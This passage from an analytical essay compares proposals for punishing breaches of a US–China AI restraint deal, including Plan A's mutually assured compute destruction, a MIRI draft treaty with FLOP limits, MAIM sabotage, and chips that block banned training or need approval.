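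The short games also removed a danger that a real victim would face, which is that forgiving one breach invites another. In the second period, a cheater who expected the victim to choose High did best by choosing High too, so it had no reason to cheat again, and the pair then separated. Two AI powers would have to keep dealing with each other, and the violator would remember that it had got away with a breach. That would make the victim more reluctant to forgive than the students were.

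On the other hand, punishing a cheater in the laboratory could not cause a catastrophe. Playing Low instead of High cost each student about 69 cents. If most victims who could talk would rather forgive than lose that much, a government that fears losing control of AI would have a far stronger reason to forgive. The finding that talking leads to forgiveness therefore seems more likely to apply to states than the finding that cooperation continues despite forgiveness.

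## How do current proposals for AI restraint answer a breach?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to a dialogue on AI but not to any limit on its development, so the detailed plans for answering a breach come from people outside government. Under the main plans, the victim would destroy the violator's computers or sabotage its project, or chips would be built to block uses that break the rules. None of these plans relies on the threat to resume the race.

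### Data centres within the rival's reach

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a plan, called Plan A, in the form of a fictional history of the coming years. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the deal pauses progress in AI software from about 2030 but lets both countries keep adding chips, because large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller, cleverer models whose reasoning people can't read.

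The extra chips would make a breach far more dangerous. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times the computing power it had when the pause began, and by 2040 about 10,000 times. A violator could use it for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Using the AI Futures Project's own estimates, Forethought calculates that an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040.

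Plan A would answer a breach with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them encrypted messages. If either country catches the other cheating, it destroys the other's data centres and stops sending the messages.

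According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the threat is to destroy only the computing power added after the deal. Each country keeps in storage roughly what it had before the deal. A race could follow the destruction, but it would be much slower than one with all the new chips.

### Who decides that someone has broken the deal?

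Under Plan A, everyone can see how everyone else trains frontier models, and an international body called the Consortium bans training methods it considers too dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan doesn't specify how the Consortium would reach a decision. In one scene, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to ban it if the United States does too.

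The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes, and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Radar can show that a rival has launched its missiles, but experts disagree about whether a training method is dangerous.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thinks openness backed by the threat of destruction is still much better than no deal. That may be true, but a vague rule is hard to enforce. It gives the violator an excuse, and it gives a victim who is reluctant to punish the breach a reason to accept that excuse, much as the exemption for satellite-tracking radars did at Krasnoyarsk.

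### Would the victim go through with it?

The threat to race isn't credible in the first months of Gan's simulation, which draws on the same group's work, so a different punishment may be necessary. But Forethought's greatest doubt about Plan A is that the victim of a breach wouldn't carry out the threat to destroy the cheater's data centres either. Nuclear deterrence works because a state that attacks expects an attack in return. Under Plan A, the victim is supposed to attack, and fear of retaliation discourages it from doing so. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could race and keep them.

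Destroying the data centres might not remove the violator's lead, because the violator could copy its new models elsewhere first. It could also leave China further behind. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%, but the United States has 80% of the stored computing power and China only 8%. Punishing the United States would reduce China from more than half of its rival's computing power to a tenth. For the same reason, the American threat against China is more believable than the Chinese threat against the United States.

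Bombing data centres wouldn't be enough, because a violator with chip factories and billions of robots could soon rebuild them. Plan A therefore leaves the factories and robots open to attack too, and Forethought points out that carrying out this threat would destroy most of the physical economy. Suppose a government values a catastrophe at −100 and the loss of its own AI industry at −30. It should attack only if doing so lowers the chance of a catastrophe by at least about 30 percentage points. A president less worried about AI than the one who signed the deal might doubt that an attack would lower it that much.

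If the violator offers to stop, attacking does even less to reduce the danger, and both countries would rather keep their data centres. The threat to attack is then open to renegotiation for the same reason as grim trigger. It might force a violator to stop, but a state that expected to be spared if it stopped would have little to lose by attempting a breach.

The encrypted messages are a more believable threat because a victim could use them to switch off the violator's chips without bombing anything, and could switch the chips back on later. But the violator might have secretly disabled the mechanism. The violator could also switch off the victim's chips in return, and both sides would then want to end the shutdown.

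Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. Like other automatic penalties, this would prevent anyone from forgiving the breach, but it would also leave no time to correct a false alarm.

### Do exposed data centres invite an attack?

A state that fears a secret intelligence explosion in the other country may be tempted to start its own first. A violator would also have reason to destroy its rival's data centres as soon as the rival discovered the breach.

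*Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a state could use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' data centres. China might in turn worry about what an unstable American president would do.

The plan discourages surprise attacks somewhat. If China destroyed the American data centres in Mongolia, the United States could still attack the Chinese ones in Canada with ordinary weapons. But this deterrent is weaker if the attacker's new AI systems can disrupt its rival's forces. Forethought would forbid each country to keep troops near its own data centres, so that it couldn't defend them.

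A third AI power would complicate punishment. If Europe put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither country could destroy all of them on its own. The United States would have to trust China to destroy its share, and China and Europe could cheat together.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* considers a breakdown of the deal a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project. Forethought leans towards a different starting point, in which countries stop adding chips and improve software slowly. Software improvements would leak to secret projects more easily, but a race after a breach would be slower, and the victim would have less to destroy. Countries could also add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built.

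### A treaty with a number in it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define a breach much more precisely in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model.

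| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Owning chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, and so about two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence.

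The treaty assumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This rules out many excuses for a small breach. But the victim also has to believe that a small overrun is that serious, and the treaty requires any forceful response to be proportionate.

The United States and China are the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, which can order a surprise inspection or rule that a country has broken the treaty. An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and it must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's order. But the Council decides by consensus, so either superpower could veto an inspection of its own sites or a ruling against itself.

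The victim can act without the Council. If it has credible evidence, it may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, it must try measures such as sanctions first. The treaty forbids other members to retaliate. The victim has to stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended or the violator has surrendered or destroyed the chips.

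So a violator that gives up can expect the attacks to end. If it loses only the secret site, the treaty deters it only if the site is worth more to it than its gain from the breach. In the running example, chips lost a year after the breach must be worth at least 1.11 to the violator, as with the payments discussed earlier. If the victim stops the training run early, the violator gains much less, so a smaller loss is enough to deter it.

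The Council can also order a violator to give up AI hardware. This would be close to penance if the victim received the hardware, but the draft doesn't specify who gets it, and a superpower could veto the order. A milder punishment needs no vote. American and Chinese inspectors must each approve every medium-sized training run, so the victim's inspectors could block all of the violator's for a year. The victim would lose nothing unless the violator blocked its runs in return.

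A country that resumed the race in response to another's breach would be breaking the treaty too. It could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, and other countries could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work. Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go beyond anything they found in past treaties. They also note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions failed to stop its nuclear programme.

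### Sabotage instead of a race

States can also sabotage each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage by rivals already deters AI powers from trying to dominate AI, and they named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls mutually assured compute destruction "a version of MAIM", but under MAIM each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

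*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* sets out the case for encouraging this. If rivals can cripple any attempt to build superintelligence alone, states have to develop AI on terms that their rivals at least tacitly accept. Development would be slower than in an unrestrained race, leaving more time for safety research, and no single country or company could dominate.

Sabotage has an advantage over racing because it can stop the first dangerous project instead of adding a second. In the moderately dangerous case from the section on whether the victim would race, a permanent race is worth −10 to each state and lasting restraint is worth 20. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of restoring restraint for good, and that if it fails, the victim falls behind for a year and then both race. Sabotage is then worth 4.75 to the victim, much better than the −10 from a permanent race.

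But sabotage could also start a war. If the victim's payoff from a war is −100, sabotage is better than racing only if the chance of war is below about 14%.

The victim could instead accept the violator's promise to stop. Suppose that if the violator breaks this promise, the victim again falls behind for a year before both race. The victim should then accept the promise if the violator is at least as likely to keep it as sabotage is to work, because accepting it, unlike sabotage, carries no risk of war. A violator with a convincing excuse could therefore escape sabotage, just as it could persuade the victim not to race.

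The victim also needs good evidence before it attacks. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that counting a rival's chips and data centres probably won't predict its progress accurately. In the earlier example where an alarm raised a 10% suspicion to 53%, a state that attacked would still have a 47% chance of hitting an innocent rival. A bombing can't be undone, unlike a race that began by mistake, which the two governments can call off.

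Hendrycks and his co-authors want the two countries to communicate, verify each other's activities and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would make mistakes less likely and less deadly. But states that cooperated this closely might also be able to agree on a formal limit.

Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a precedent for sabotage and military strikes. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The 2025 attacks led international inspectors to leave, and a state that bombs a data centre might likewise lose its best way to find out what the violator does next.

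### Chips that refuse

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mentioned earlier as a way to cap a short race, are meant to stop chips from running banned training jobs, so that nobody would have to punish an attempt. A device attached to the chips, inside a case designed to resist tampering, would check their work against agreed rules. The two governments could still agree to change the rules, but they would have no punishment to call off.

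The devices can't control chips that don't have them. Scher and colleagues warn that technology for checking chips remotely is at an early stage and that owners might not install the necessary updates. They therefore want to locate existing chips and give inspectors physical access to them. A violator could still tamper with the devices or use hidden chips, and the victim would then have to decide how to respond.

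Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out. Each superpower could have a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips, or both could keep important data centres in third countries that would seize or destroy them if the owner left the treaty. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working.

Regular approvals could make penance easier to enforce. After a breach, the victim could withhold approval from some of the violator's chips for a year and then restore it. The violator couldn't avoid this punishment by refusing it, as Canada did with the Kyoto penalty. In the running example, the victim could keep to the limit that year and still get 2, so it would gain nothing by forgiving unless the violator offered something extra. But the violator might retaliate by withholding approval from the victim's chips, and both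 would then want to end the dispute. A neutral body could prevent this by controlling the approvals, but it would have to decide which country had cheated.

### Would states cheat under any limit?

The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of succeeding under Plan A and so wouldn't be worth trying. But whether it is worth trying also depends on what happens if it fails. Suppose success is worth 100, the chance of success is 10%, and the victim discovers every failure. Cheating is then a bad bet only if the violator loses more than about 11 when an attempt fails. If the victim forgives failures, cheating is worthwhile even with a 10% chance of success.

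A reader of the group's blog argued that China would gain by signing the deal and cheating, even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. The reader did not account for the deal's limits on China's own open research, but a state that expected to lose an open race might accept those limits.

Better algorithms could make a limit on computing power much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run just small enough to avoid their treaty's monitoring could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. They therefore want to restrict research as well. Under Plan A, companies publish their research and the Consortium bans the dangerous methods, so a violator could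 start using those methods immediately.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant asked how any deal could last once both governments knew of an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence in secret. Each would have to be so worried about losing control that it refused to use the algorithm even if its rival could never find out. The participant thought this possible but much harder than reaching the original deal. Governments this worried would no longer need a threat to keep them from cheating.

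### How the punishments compare

| Proposal | Does the punishment harm both sides? | Does it benefit the victim? | Does it end by a set date? | Can the victim waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: destroying data centres | Yes | Only if it prevents a greater danger | No | Yes, unless machines make the decision |
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues: sanctions, then sabotage or strikes | Mainly the violator, but both if it leads to war | Yes, if it stops the project without a war | No, it ends when the threat does | Yes |
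| MAIM: sabotage | Mainly the violator, but both if it leads to war | Yes, if it stops the project without a war | No | Yes |
| Chips that block banned training | No, it only blocks the attempt | Yes, it prevents the breach | Not applicable | No, but both governments could change the rules |
| Chips that need regular approval | Only the violator, unless it retaliates | Not directly, but the victim needn't lose anything | It could | Yes |
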